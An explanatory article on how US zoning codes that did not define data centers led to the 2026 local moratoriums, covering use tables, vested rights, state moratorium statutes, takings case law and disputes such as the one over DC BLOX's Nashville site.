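# How zoning codes that did not define data centers led to the January 2026 moratoriums, and the rules that followed

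## How zoning codes treat data centers they do not mention

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. Banks, universities and phone companies have kept small ones for decades. Demand for artificial intelligence has led to far larger ones, and developers now propose them in suburbs, small cities and farm townships that have no experience with the industry. Whether one can be built on a particular site depends first on the local zoning code, which divides a place into districts and lists the uses allowed in each. Many of these codes do not mention data centers. In January 2026, several US local governments, including Saline in Michigan, New Orleans, and Roswell in Georgia, temporarily stopped accepting or approving data center applications so they could decide what their codes should contain.

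### Why data centers are hard to classify

Planners in DeKalb County, Georgia (2025), drafted a definition of a data center as a physical room, building or facility that houses the infrastructure for running and delivering applications. Because the definition includes rooms, it covers a server closet in a law office as well as a campus of several hundred acres, so the rules have to account for size.

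Floor area alone is a poor guide to a data center's size, so planners also look at electric power, measured in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a survey of local moratoriums across the country, puts the power use of a very large data center at 200 to 400 watts per square foot, up to fifty times that of a typical commercial building. At that density, a 250,000-square-foot building draws 50 to 100 MW. Project Sail, a proposed campus in Coweta County, southwest of Atlanta, would draw about 900 MW across some 4.3 million square feet, according to *Georgia Moratoria* (2026), the survey's companion list for the state. That is just over 200 watts per square foot. The industry calls the largest facilities, those of hundreds of thousands of square feet or more, hyperscale.

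Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, and removing it uses water, makes noise, or both. Some cooling systems evaporate fresh water, while closed-loop systems recirculate the same liquid. Local noise limits usually use dBA, decibels weighted to match human hearing. Bommarito's survey gives 75 to 85 dBA as the continuous outdoor noise of cooling equipment and backup generators. It does not give the distance from the equipment, which limits the figure's use because sound fades with distance.

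A hyperscale building may need only 50 to 150 permanent workers. With its big, plain shell and small parking lot, it can look like a warehouse from the road. Its electrical load is typical of heavy industry, and its substations and generators look more like a utility's. Bommarito concludes that data centers fit none of the usual zoning categories (warehouse, office, light industry) and reports that local governments cite this problem more often than any other reason when they adopt a moratorium.

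### How a zoning code works

Zoning codes in the United States rely on lists of land uses. Every state has a zoning statute derived from a model law that the federal government published in the 1920s. A local code has a map, which puts each property in a district, and a text, which sets the rules for each district. The core of the text is usually a use table, with uses down one side and districts across the top. A mark in a cell shows how the code treats that use in that district.

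One common mark means "by right." A landowner may then build without a public hearing or a vote if the plans meet the written standards for height, parking, drainage and setback, which is the minimum distance between a building and a property line, a home or another protected use. Staff check the plans and must approve them if they comply, no matter how many neighbors object.

Another mark means "conditional use," which some codes call a special use. The applicant needs case-by-case approval, usually after a hearing, and the council or board can attach conditions or refuse. Loudoun County, Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, changed data centers from a by-right use to a conditional one. Tech Policy Press' *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States* finds counties in Michigan and North Carolina doing the same, with noise studies and site assessments as part of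 the process.

A developer whose project does not fit the zoning code can request a rezoning, which moves one property into another district, or a text amendment, which changes the code's wording for everyone. DeKalb County's draft text amendment would define data centers and add them to the use table in one office district and two industrial districts, subject to extra regulations. Until such an amendment passes, a data center remains an unlisted use, one that the code neither defines nor names in its tables.

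A moratorium is a temporary stop on accepting or approving applications for a kind of development while officials study or write rules. Bommarito treats three features as essential: the stop is temporary, officials tie it to active planning, and it responds to an identified concern. The most common lengths are 180 days and one year. Some moratoriums end early when new rules are adopted, as in Mason, Michigan, which lifted a 90-day moratorium after less than five weeks when it adopted a new zoning district for technology. States differ widely in how far they let local governments go in using moratoriums.

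### What happens to a use that is not on the list

Local governments have at least three ways of handling a use that their zoning code does not list. These lead to very different results for a data center, and a resident reading the use table often could not tell which one applied.

Some zoning codes prohibit any use they do not list. In Griffin, a city south of Atlanta, the council voted 7–0 on January 13, 2026, for a 180-day moratorium on "technological facilities," a category that includes data centers and cryptocurrency mines. According to WSB-TV (2026), the council wrote in its resolution that the city's development code did not specifically allow such facilities, "either by right or special use permit." Read that way, the code already prohibited data centers before the moratorium.

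The council also wrote in the same resolution that data centers are a legitimate land use, one that a city can reasonably regulate but cannot prohibit altogether. If omission from the table means prohibition in every district, Griffin in effect already had the total ban that its council believed it could not impose. This explains why the city paused a use that its code already kept out. The moratorium gave staff until July to study how other places around Atlanta had handled data centers and to propose standards on power, water, noise and traffic.

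Other Georgia governments have drawn different conclusions from similar facts. In February 2026, commissioners in Bulloch County found that their code listed data centers as neither a permitted nor a conditional use. They evidently did not think this settled the question, because they took 90 days to decide whether to prohibit or regulate them. Fayetteville, another city near Atlanta, went further than Griffin thought possible. By March 5 it had amended its code to prohibit new data centers in every district, according to *Georgia Moratoria*. Some places have omitted data centers from their codes on purpose. Tech Policy Press lists Warrenton, Virginia, and Big Rapids Township, Michigan, among the places that removed data centers from their permitted uses, which in effect bans them from the areas concerned. Roswell's code also prohibits by default any use it does not list.

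In other places, staff apply the rules for the listed use that a data center most resembles. Cobb County, northwest of Atlanta, adopted its code in 1972. In an agenda item quoted by East Cobb News, county officials wrote that the code "gives no consideration for this more modern land use." They named a private utility and a warehouse as the two closest matches. Cobb allows both uses by right in its light and heavy industrial districts.

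Griffin's code shut data centers out by not mentioning them, while the same kind of omission in Cobb County's code allowed them on industrial land without a hearing. Cobb's commissioners adopted a moratorium of up to six months on February 24, 2026, before any developer had formally proposed a data center in the parts of Cobb that the county governs. In August they extended it to February 24, 2027. Covington, east of Atlanta, had acted in January out of a similar concern that data centers were allowed by right in its industrial zones. Aurora, Illinois, had also treated them as warehouses.

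Reading a code by analogy is useful because no council can list every future kind of business, and a town that refused each new one until the council amended the code would turn away many harmless shops and workshops. But the answer depends on which features officials compare. A data center resembles a warehouse in its shell, staffing and truck traffic, which warehouse standards regulate, but differs in power demand, water use and nighttime noise, which those standards seldom cover. In Cobb, it made no difference whether a data center was treated as a warehouse or a utility, because both led to by-right approval. In a county that allows warehouses by right but makes utilities a conditional use, the choice would decide whether the neighbors got a hearing.

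The applicant's description of the project could also affect how it was classified. In guidance published in May 2026, Cuyahoga County, Ohio, warned its towns and suburbs that a data center application may arrive under a vague label such as "light industrial" (Jackson and Bernard, 2026, *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*). Such a label delays classification where the code lists data centers, but where staff look for the nearest listed use, they may adopt the label without asking whether the project is a data center.

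**An official's decision.** Sandy Springs, across the Chattahoochee River from Roswell, lets an official decide how to treat data centers, according to a study by Roswell's planning staff. Cobb's approach also requires someone to judge what a data center resembles, but Cobb's staff put their answer in writing before any application came in. Where an official has yet to decide, neither a developer buying land nor a family buying the house next to it can look up the answer.

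### The same building in three towns

Suppose a developer owns 40 acres in a light industrial district, between a furniture warehouse and a subdivision. The developer applies to build a 250,000-square-foot data center that would draw 60 MW, with a row of diesel generators along the back. The town's code allows warehouses by right in this district and does not mention data centers.

If the town prohibits unlisted uses, staff refuse the application without considering the building's merits, such as its noise or water use. Rezoning the land would not help, because no other district lists data centers either. The developer has to ask the council for a text amendment, which requires a public hearing and a vote, or sue on the ground that the town has unlawfully excluded a legitimate use.

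If staff apply the nearest listed use, they may well choose "warehouse," and the developer gets approval without a hearing. The reviewer checks setbacks, height, parking and storm drains, but not the 60 MW power demand or the generators, because the warehouse standards don't cover them. Residents of the nearby subdivision may first learn of the project when grading begins. By then the developer may have a vested right, which is a legal right to finish the project under the rules in force at filing or approval, and a later change to the code would not apply to this site.

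If an official decides, the project may get either result or something in between, such as treatment as a utility that needs conditional approval. The developer can improve the odds of approval by stressing the building's plain shell and few employees, while opponents who learn of the request in time can point to the substation. Whoever loses can usually appeal to a local board, which must again compare the data center with the uses in the table.

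The purpose of a moratorium therefore depends on how a town's code treats data centers. Where the code already prohibits them by default, a moratorium gives the town time to replace a ban that may not survive a lawsuit. Where staff would approve a data center as a warehouse, it prevents them from issuing the permit. Where an official has discretion, it relieves that official of a difficult decision until the council has made a rule.

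### The moratoriums of January 2026

The table lists seven moratoriums that local governments adopted in January 2026, with the gap in the zoning code or other reason that each government cited. The Georgia entries draw mainly on *Georgia Moratoria*. The other entries draw on WXYZ's *Northville City Council unanimously approves 12-month data center moratorium* (2026) and the text of Almira Township's *Ordinance #26-01 of 2026* (2026).

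| Place | Date | Length | Gap or other reason cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northville, Michigan | Early January | 12 months | "Potential gaps" in the zoning ordinance; no application pending |
| Covington, Georgia | January 5, ratified January 20 | To July 4 | Data centers treated as by right in industrial zones |
| Roswell, Georgia | January 12 | 90 days, to April 12 | Code under review for data center standards; worries about utilities and the river |
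| Griffin, Georgia | January 13 | 180 days | Code did not allow the use by right or by special use permit |
| Thomas County, Georgia | January 20 | 12 months | No gap; too little information on electricity, jobs and household bills |
| Almira Township, Michigan | January 28 | 6 months, plus up to two extensions of 3 months | A "new land use" without rules, but mainly groundwater and fisheries |
| Fayetteville, Georgia | January 29 | 90 days | No gap; applications for data center sites |

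Saline, New Orleans, and Madison, Wisconsin, began moratoriums in January 2026. The codes in Saline and New Orleans did not define data centers, while Madison's had an old telecommunications category that might cover them. New Orleans imposed its moratorium through an interim zoning district, a temporary layer of zoning that bars a use.

Thomas County passed its moratorium because its commissioners wanted to know more before any data center plans arrived, rather than because of a gap in its zoning code. Fayetteville's moratorium came two days after a proposal for a site north of a shopping center was turned down at a planning and zoning meeting. It covered annexations, rezonings, variances and concept plans, which are the steps a developer takes when current zoning does not allow a project. Lordstown, Ohio, also passed a data center moratorium in January, and Bommarito lists its reasons as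 electric load, water demand and the capacity of local infrastructure.

The board of Almira Township, in the northwest of Michigan's Lower Peninsula, called data centers a new land use and ordered the planning commission to start on zoning rules, but most of the board's findings concern water. All of the township's 3,873 residents depend on groundwater, and the board cited a figure of up to five million gallons a day for one hyperscale facility, the amount 50,000 people would use. It also feared that warm discharge water would harm brown trout and cisco, and with them the tourism the township depends on. The five million gallons is an upper figure, and a closed-loop design would need far less, so the finding supports the study the board ordered better than it would support a ban.

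Northville shows how a gap in the code and opposition to data centers can go together. The city had no application, and its community development director told WXYZ that the council hoped to "prevent potentially an unwanted use." A gap worries a council mainly when it might allow something the council does not want. Roswell's reasons were also mixed. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Roswell approves temporary moratorium on new data centers* (2026) describes the moratorium as time to consider zoning and land-use rules, including rules on environmental effects and heavy utility use. *Georgia Moratoria* lists the new council's concerns about land-use fit, utility demand, environmental effects and the Chattahoochee watershed. With reasons this mixed, it is risky to classify every moratorium as "gap" or "no gap" from a line in a news story.

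Bommarito names the misfit between data centers and zoning categories as the most frequent reason for moratoriums, but only 39.8 percent of the texts in the national survey document a regulatory gap as the basis for acting. That figure is based on 348 texts, which include moratoriums on solar farms, wind turbines and battery storage as well as data centers. A larger share, 58.9 percent, do not define the use they stop. If a council pauses "data centers" without defining them, staff still have to decide whether the server room in a new hospital counts as one.

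The moratoriums in the table last from 90 days to a year, and the national median is 365 days. Bommarito considers 45 to 90 days long enough for a simple change to the code but too short for a full study. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on data centers, recommends at least 180 days in its guide *Bans and Moratoriums* so that residents have a real chance to take part. Roswell and Fayetteville gave themselves little time by either standard.

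### How many local governments have done this

Bommarito counted at least 222 moratoriums in 30 states as of April 2026, including 35 in Ohio, 34 in Michigan and 24 in Georgia. About 207 covered data centers; the rest covered only other uses, such as solar, wind or battery storage. Officials adopted 130 in the first four months of 2026, compared with 59 in all of 2025. The total is a count of legal documents and includes some that officials had proposed but not yet adopted. It also includes moratoriums that had ended. Only 14 of Georgia's 24 were still in force at the end of April; one had been rescinded, and the others had expired or been replaced by permanent rules.

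Later counts are higher, but they do not all measure the same thing. By the end of June, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) counted more than 300 bans since 2023, including permanent ones. In August, *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join in* (Stan, 2026) put the number of towns and counties that block or restrict data centers above 500, and the Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cited more than 530 local laws that ban or restrict them. A law that restricts data centers may be only a setback rule, so these totals include places that never paused development.

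In the same month, the National League of Cities counted far fewer, finding 76 local governments that had at least attempted a moratorium or a ban, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). Its narrower definition explains part of the difference but surely not all of it, because Bommarito had already found more than twice as many by April, and Route Fifty itself thought the true figure was probably higher. KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026), published on October 7, gives the newest national count, which covers towns, cities and counties with either a moratorium or a ban. Most of the local moratoriums are pauses for writing standards rather than attempts to keep the industry out permanently, according to Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026).

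None of these totals measures how much construction has stopped. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed capacity at 2.3 gigawatts (2,300 MW), compared with 38 gigawatts due to come online in 2027. One reason the delayed capacity is small is that some places had no project to delay. Northville, Thomas County and Cobb County all acted without a pending data center application, and Griffin had no confirmed project inside the city. These places can still change the rules for the next applicant, which a count of delayed projects does not measure.

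The moratoriums were still spreading and getting longer at the end of 2026. Voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers by November 4, and 46 of the results favored tighter control, according to Ballotpedia figures reported in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). On November 9, the city council in Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to keep its moratorium in place until June 30, 2027, because officials wanted more time to work out the rules.

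## When a local government may pause building to write rules

Griffin's zoning code already excluded data centers when the council paused them. It seems the city could have refused every data center application under that code while staff drafted standards, without a moratorium. But banning a use by leaving it out of the code has weaknesses. A landowner can ask the council to change the zoning, and an official can classify a data center as a warehouse or an office. A developer can file early enough to lock in the old rules, or sue, arguing that the city has shut out a legitimate business. A moratorium helps with some of these problems much more than with others.

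### What a pause adds to a prohibition

A zoning code that omits data centers may block a building permit, but a landowner can still apply for a rezoning or a text amendment. The council can usually vote the request down, so a pause mostly spares it from judging a large project without standards. A pause matters more in Minnesota, where the law treats a zoning request as approved if the city misses a 60-day deadline. According to Bommarito, a temporary ordinance there suspends the deadline.

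A local government has a better reason to pause when its code does not say how to classify a data center. Nashville's old code did not distinguish a small server room from a purpose-built campus. When DC BLOX, an Atlanta company, proposed a data center next to the Nashville Zoo, the zoning administrator first classified it as a general office and later as a warehouse with some office space, according to Baxtel's *Nashville Authorizes Eminent Domain for DC BLOX Site Near Zoo*. The site's industrial district permitted both uses. A moratorium that names data centers takes this decision away from the zoning administrator while it lasts.

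A moratorium ordinance on the Savannah, Georgia, city council's agenda would stop new data centers of 10 MW or more. It would also stop the conversion of any warehouse or industrial building of at least 200,000 square feet to a data center, regardless of how much power the data center drew. Griffin faced less risk from a generous classification because its council had put its own reading of the code in writing, though an appeals board or a judge could still have disagreed.

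A pause protects a city least against a claim of total exclusion, because data centers remain completely excluded while it runs. It may still help the city in court, since the city can point to an end date and to rules in preparation. That matters in a state such as Michigan, where a statute limits a community's power to exclude a land use altogether. The defense weakens if the city never adopts the rules.

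### Vested rights and the race to file

The date a developer gains a vested right often determines whether a new ordinance applies to the project that prompted it. States set that date differently. In some, a developer gains the right by filing a complete permit application, according to the law firm Vorys. In others, the right arises when the city issues a permit, and in still others only after the developer has an approval and a record of substantial reliance on it.

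Where developers secure the right to build under the existing code by filing an application, a council that spends six months drafting standards in public gives every interested developer six months to file. A moratorium prevents this by stopping the city from accepting applications. A council has less need of a moratorium where the right arises only when the permit is issued, because it can usually change the code while the application is pending.

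DC BLOX filed for a building permit before Nashville changed its rules. WPLN News' *Why Nashville will struggle to block the DC BLOX data center* explains that a recently amended Tennessee law lets a developer argue that the rules in place when it filed still apply. Akers reports in *DC BLOX Sues Metro Over Data Center Moratorium* that the Metro Council, which governs Nashville and its county, passed permanent data center rules and a moratorium at the same meeting on July 21, 2026. The moratorium ran to December 1. The permanent rules prohibit large data centers within half a mile of a zoo.

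Zoning administrator Joey Hargis concluded that the old rules still governed the site. "You can't change the rules midstream," he told the Board of Zoning Appeals on December 3 (Elliott, 2026, *Nashville Zoo-area data center faces setback, but another appeal awaits*). He added that he loved the new ordinance and did not like the outcome.

The board unanimously disagreed with him and ruled that DC BLOX had not established vested rights, so the July rules apply, according to Focal News' *Metro Zoning Board Rejects DC BLOX Data Center Near Nashville Zoo* (2026). The company's attorney had argued that a right to the zoning vests with the application, while the zoo's attorney had argued that a building permit vests only when the city issues it. DC BLOX can still challenge the decision, and a local board cannot settle what the state law means for other developers.

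Nashville's moratorium contributed little to this result. The permanent rules passed the same day and would have governed later applicants without the moratorium, and the dispute with DC BLOX was over whether an earlier filing counted. The pause would have mattered far more if the council had stopped issuing permits before the company filed. Baxtel reports that the city has also authorized taking the land by eminent domain for its own offices and warehouses, which would end the project whichever rules apply.

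Moratoriums differ in how they treat applications already on file. On June 8, 2026, Charlotte, North Carolina, stopped accepting data center applications for 150 days, but projects with a complete application or an approval can continue, according to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Under Savannah's text, pending applications would keep their filing dates but would not be decided until the pause ended. A 2025 Indiana statute bars local governments from applying a moratorium to applications already submitted.

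### Where the power comes from

Local governments get their lawmaking power from the states. Each state has a general authority to protect public health, safety and welfare, called the police power, and delegates parts of it to local governments through zoning statutes. States may also grant home rule, which gives a local government broad authority over its own affairs except where the state prohibits something.

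Under the opposite principle, Dillon's Rule, a local government has only the powers the state has granted expressly or by necessary implication, plus those essential to its purposes. Bommarito counts about 31 states that apply some form of it. Many states mix the two. Michigan, for example, gives cities home rule but limits townships to the powers in its statutes.

A council can base a moratorium on its zoning power or its general police power. An interim zoning ordinance temporarily removes a use from the use table or freezes the zoning map, so the council has to follow the notice and hearing steps for a zoning change. A police power ordinance regulates an activity, such as building data centers, and involves fewer steps. But if a judge decides it regulates land use, it can be invalid because the council didn't follow the steps for a zoning change. Savannah's text cites home rule, zoning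 power and police power, so the city can still rely on the others if a court rejects one.

Bommarito counts thirteen states with statutes that expressly authorize and regulate moratoriums, and another five with less complete provisions. The table lists six of the thirteen, based on Bommarito's summaries.

| State | First term | Longest total | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | A reasonable period, with reasons given | No fixed limit | Officials must state the problem, the alternatives they considered, the approvals they are suspending, the end date and the work they will do |
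| Minnesota | 12 months | About 30 months, plus 120 days in some cases | The city must have a comprehensive plan or be preparing one |
| California | 45 days | 2 years | Four-fifths vote and a finding of a "current and immediate threat" |
| Wisconsin | 12 months | 18 months | Hearing, a stated problem and a link to the comprehensive plan; county boards cannot use the statute |
| Washington | 6 months, or 1 year with a work plan | No limit | New hearing and findings for each six-month renewal |
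| Rhode Island | 120 days | 210 days | The pause must protect land uses planned in a newly adopted comprehensive plan |

These statutes determine whether a local government may impose a moratorium, and they also set conditions that a challenger can argue it failed to meet. North Carolina lets a council extend a moratorium only if it has taken all reasonable and feasible steps to deal with the original problem. California requires a written progress report ten days before a moratorium expires. Rhode Island's condition would rule out most of the January pauses, since a council that has just found a gap in its code rarely has a new comprehensive plan that covers data centers.

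Michigan and Georgia have no such statute, so their local governments infer the power from home rule, zoning law and the police power. Michigan's zoning act allows interim zoning ordinances but does not use the word "moratorium." According to Bommarito, no Michigan appellate court has upheld a moratorium longer than six months. This lack of precedent is not a legal limit, but it makes Northville's 12-month moratorium riskier than Almira Township's initial six-month one.

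In *Board of Supervisors of Fairfax County v. Horne* (1975), Virginia's highest court struck down an emergency moratorium on filing site plans and preliminary subdivision plats because the state's zoning statutes gave the county no express or implied power to impose one. Two years later, in *Matthews v. Board of Zoning Appeals of Greene County*, the court rejected a possible substitute for a moratorium, an interim zoning scheme with a single district. It found the scheme arbitrary because it bore no relation to the eight districts that the county later created. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court also ruled against moratoriums in *Naylor v. Township of Hellam* (2001).

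Loudoun County concluded that it could not lawfully impose a blanket moratorium, so it went directly to making data centers a conditional use. Under *Horne*, a Virginia county can change its rules but cannot freeze applications while it does so, so developers can keep filing.

A state legislature can also override local rules, a power called preemption. West Virginia did this for data centers in 2025 with House Bill 2014. Projects that the state certifies are exempt from local zoning, noise ordinances, building permits and inspections, though they must still meet the State Building Code. A town therefore cannot regulate these projects by filling a gap in its zoning code.

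Bommarito writes in one passage that House Bill 2014 bars any local law on data centers or microgrids, which are small self-contained power networks, and in another that it bars local moratoriums and bans. Under the second description, a town would still be free to write ordinary standards for projects without state certification.

### Whether a resolution is enough

A zoning code is an ordinance, which a council adopts after public notice and a hearing. Courts in several states have held that a council can suspend an ordinance only by adopting another with the same formalities, which lawyers call the equal dignity rule. In *Simpkins v. City of Gaffney* (1993), the South Carolina Court of Appeals struck down a moratorium on building permits because the council had adopted it by a simple motion. Michigan courts apply the same principle to repealing or amending an ordinance.

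Georgia takes the opposite view. In *City of Roswell v. Outdoor Systems, Inc.* (2001), a billboard case, the state's Supreme Court held that a "truly temporary moratorium" is not a final legislative action, so the state's zoning procedures law does not apply to it. A Georgia council can therefore stop applications by resolution, as Griffin did. If a council keeps renewing its resolution, however, a challenger could argue that the moratorium is not "truly temporary." Savannah took the safer course of writing its moratorium as an ordinance, which states that the city gave notice and held a hearing under the zoning procedures law.

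The equal dignity rule protects landowners from a sudden freeze, but it also removes much of the benefit of a pause. If a council needs weeks of notice and a hearing to stop applications, developers can file during those weeks, and the council might be able to pass a simple text amendment just as quickly. As a compromise, North Carolina requires only seven days' published notice and one hearing for a moratorium of up to 60 days. Some other states let officials impose a moratorium in an emergency and hold the hearing afterward, within 60 days.

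### How courts judge a pause

Judges generally defer to local officials on zoning. In *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty Co.* (1926), the case that upheld zoning, the US Supreme Court held that a zoning decision stands if its validity is "fairly debatable." A moratorium with a plausible planning purpose nearly always passes that test. Developers have more room to argue that a moratorium takes their property. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. In *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), the Court held that this applies even to a temporary taking, so few towns could afford a building moratorium if every one counted as a taking.

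The Court dealt with that problem in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The agency had used two successive moratoriums to stop development near Lake Tahoe for about 32 months while it wrote a regional plan. More than 2,000 property owners sued. They relied on the rule from *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) that a regulation is automatically a taking if it permanently removes all economic use of land.

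The justices voted 6–3 not to apply that rule to a temporary halt to building. They reasoned that a court must value a property over its whole life. Land that nobody can build on for 32 months still has value because its owner can use it afterward, so a court cannot look at those months alone and conclude that the owner has lost everything.

Courts instead judge temporary moratoriums under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), a test owners seldom win. Courts weigh the economic impact on the owner, the interference with expectations on which the owner has spent money, and the character of the government's action. Suppose the developer with 40 acres between a furniture warehouse and a subdivision faces a six-month pause on a 60 MW data center. The economic impact is modest because the pause will end and the land is still worth something as a warehouse site. The developer's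 expectations carry more weight if staff had confirmed in writing that a data center counted as a warehouse and the developer then paid for engineering. The character of the action favors the town if the pause covers every data center in town, but it favors the developer if the council designed the pause around this one site.

Bommarito's summary of *Tahoe-Sierra* overstates both the majority's approval of the moratoriums and its caution about long ones. The owners had not pursued a *Penn Central* claim on appeal, so the justices decided only that the moratoriums, which lasted 32 months, were not automatically a taking. Bommarito describes this as upholding the 32 months. The majority wrote only that it "may well be true" that a moratorium longer than a year deserves "special skepticism," and it declined to set a limit. Bommarito presents the decision as a caution against any moratorium that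 long.

Courts also look at what officials do after they adopt a pause. In *Almquist v. Town of Marshan* (1976), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a moratorium is valid if the town adopts it in good faith and for a limited time, proceeds promptly with its study, and then adopts rules quickly. A council that adopts a moratorium in good faith in January can still fail this test by July if it has hired no consultant and drafted nothing. The *Tahoe-Sierra* majority also said it might have decided differently without evidence of the agency's diligence and good faith.

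In *Schafer v. City of New Orleans* (1984), the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas warned that the label "temporary" is "but a ruse" when it has no substance behind it. That precedent would bind a federal trial judge hearing a challenge to New Orleans' current interim zoning district.

A developer can also argue that a council has singled it out. Under *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), even a single owner can bring an equal protection claim by showing that officials intentionally treated it differently from others in a similar position without a rational basis. A county risks such a claim if it approves one data center and then adopts a moratorium right after a second developer applies, especially if its records show that opposition to the second project was the reason.

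None of these tests requires a gap in the zoning code. Charlotte's code already defines data centers, under the name "telecommunications and data storage facilities," and the city paused them to assess infrastructure capacity, noise and other environmental concerns. A gap helps a council justify a pause because the council can point to the missing definition and standards as the reason it needs time. Giving that reason also makes an extension harder to defend once the standards exist.

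### Challenges to data center moratoriums in 2026

On June 16, 2026, the supervisors of Imperial County, California, voted unanimously to freeze all data center projects through July (Suzuki, 2026, *After months of public pressure, Imperial County passes temporary moratorium*). That is the 45 days state law allows for a first freeze. The county still had a freeze in September, when a judge struck it down for lack of evidence of a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare (Dodd, 2026, *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*).

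The county had said it wanted time to study the impact of large data centers. That purpose might have been enough under *Almquist*, but California's statute requires evidence of a threat. In a 2019 case against the city of Huntington Park, an appeals court held that inquiries and meetings with city staff before any application did not amount to such a threat. A California city with a gap in its code and no application on file would therefore have trouble justifying an emergency pause. Imperial County began work on a new moratorium to meet the judge's objections.

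DC BLOX challenged Nashville's moratorium in federal court in August. The company called it "a targeted attack" that violated the federal constitution, and noted that the property had housed a data center before, according to Axios' *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium* (2026). In October, the judge dismissed the suit without prejudice, which lets the company file again. Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* reports that one reason was the complaint's inconsistency about what kind of property interest the company claimed. *DC Blox Lawsuit Thrown Out By Judge, Preliminary Injunction Denied* (Byrom, 2026) reports that the judge also denied a preliminary injunction and gave the company 21 days to restate three of its nine claims. Because the problem lay in the complaint, the dismissal did little to settle whether the moratorium was lawful.

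Other moratoriums ended without a court ruling. Hill County, Texas, adopted a one-year moratorium, apparently the first in the state. A developer sued for $100 million in damages, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Texas County Rescinds Data Center Moratorium After $100M Lawsuit* (2026). By June 5 the county had rescinded the moratorium and adopted review policies that require more transparency from large projects (Rivas Valenzuela, *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements*, 2026). Texas counties generally have no zoning power, so Hill County had less legal support for its moratorium than a city would have had.

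In Illinois, the Logan County Board approved a 12-month moratorium in May. The state's attorney for the county then declared it invalid (Olsen, 2026, *Data center moratorium declared invalid*), which put a $5 billion Hut 8 project back on track for a possible vote as soon as August. Neither outcome is a legal precedent, but the Hill County case suggests that the size of a claim can matter as much as its merits, because a small county may not be able to risk losing. Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process* describes similar federal suits across the country, in which developers claim that new moratoriums expressly target them.

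### What the texts leave out

Many moratoriums lack provisions that would help them survive a legal challenge. Of the 348 texts that Bommarito analyzed, 77.3 percent contain no exemptions, not even for existing operations or projects that already have permits. Without an exemption, a town may have to argue about vested rights that one sentence could have protected. Most of the texts also do not define the use they pause. Although 64.3 percent state an intention to study the use, only about one in five contain the detailed findings that courts expect.

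This may also explain why only about four in ten moratoriums document a regulatory gap, which Bommarito considers the most common reason for data center moratoriums. Some councils probably acted because of a gap but did not record it. Imperial County's loss shows the risk of thin findings in a state that requires specific ones.

The percentages are approximate, and not all of the texts concern data centers. The set of 348 texts may count some moratoriums more than once, since the survey's main inventory, from which Bommarito removed duplicate extensions, lists only 222. Bommarito prepared the paper with AI research and drafting tools. A town's lawyer should check the opinions and statutes before relying on the paper, given its reading of *Tahoe-Sierra* and its two accounts of House Bill 2014.

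Savannah's ordinance is much more thorough than most. It defines a data center and exempts facilities under 10 MW, except under the warehouse rule. To prevent evasion, the city would combine the power demand of data centers within 1,000 feet of each other. The ordinance also lists six subjects for the city to study, including water supply, noise limits and warehouse conversions. The pause would last 155 days, with one possible 60-day extension.

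Savannah's text also allows exceptions, but an applicant would have to prove, among other things, that refusal would leave the property with no economically viable use. Few owners of a large warehouse could prove that. The exception seems designed mainly to protect the city from a claim under *Lucas*, and would not much help a developer whose only problem is the delay.

### Changing the code without a pause

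On January 20, 2026, three council members in Montgomery County, Maryland, outside Washington, introduced an amendment to fill the gap in the county's zoning code. The Montgomery County Council's *Zoning Text Amendment (ZTA) 26-01, Commercial Uses* (2026) would define a data center as a building or group of buildings that houses computer systems and related infrastructure to store, manage, process and transmit digital data. It would allow data centers only in industrial zones, as a conditional use. Where a site borders a residential, rural residential or mixed commercial and residential zone, each required setback would increase by 500 feet.

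An applicant would also need a noise analysis by a qualified engineer and generators that meet the federal Tier 4 emission standard. The sponsors wrote that other communities had either let the industry build wherever it liked or put up insurmountable barriers, and they rejected both approaches. They called the amendment a first step and left energy and water use largely to the state because they considered both beyond the scope of zoning. The council scheduled a public hearing for February 24.

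Montgomery County could leave applications open because it already treated any proposed data center as a communications facility, a conditional use in all zones, so no developer could build one by right. In Cobb County, leaving applications open would have allowed by-right approval of data centers on industrial land while staff drafted the rules.

A direct amendment avoids any dispute over the power to impose a moratorium, and it does not expire, so it needs no extension. It gives officials less protection against a rush of applications. In Montgomery County, a developer who applied before the amendment took effect could have sought approval in any zone, without the added 500 feet. But Maryland courts recognize a vested right only after a developer has a valid permit and has done substantial construction, so filing early would have gained the developer little.

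## New Orleans and its proposed ban on large data centers

On January 28, 2026, the New Orleans City Council told the city's planners to write rules for data centers. Unlike Montgomery County, which chose to rewrite its code without a pause, the council also stopped new data centers while the planners worked. On December 3, two council members proposed permanent rules that would ban any data center larger than 80,000 square feet.

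### The proposal near Interstate 10 and Read Boulevard

In December 2025, MS Solar Grid Data held a meeting for residents of New Orleans East about a data center it wanted to build near Interstate 10 and Read Boulevard. The city requires such a meeting before anyone can apply for a zoning change. WTOP's *New Orleans City Council bans data centers for a year* reports that the company wanted to rezone two plots from single-family residential to commercial for a "two-phase commercial technology data center." The company dates from early 2024, and its website describes plans for solar-powered data centers. It never told the city how much power or water the New Orleans East data center would use.

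The city's chief zoning official had already noted that the zoning code did not address data centers. According to the *City Planning Commission Staff Report*, the city would need a text amendment to define them and decide which districts allow them. On that reading, commercial zoning would not have helped MS Solar Grid Data, because no commercial district listed the use.

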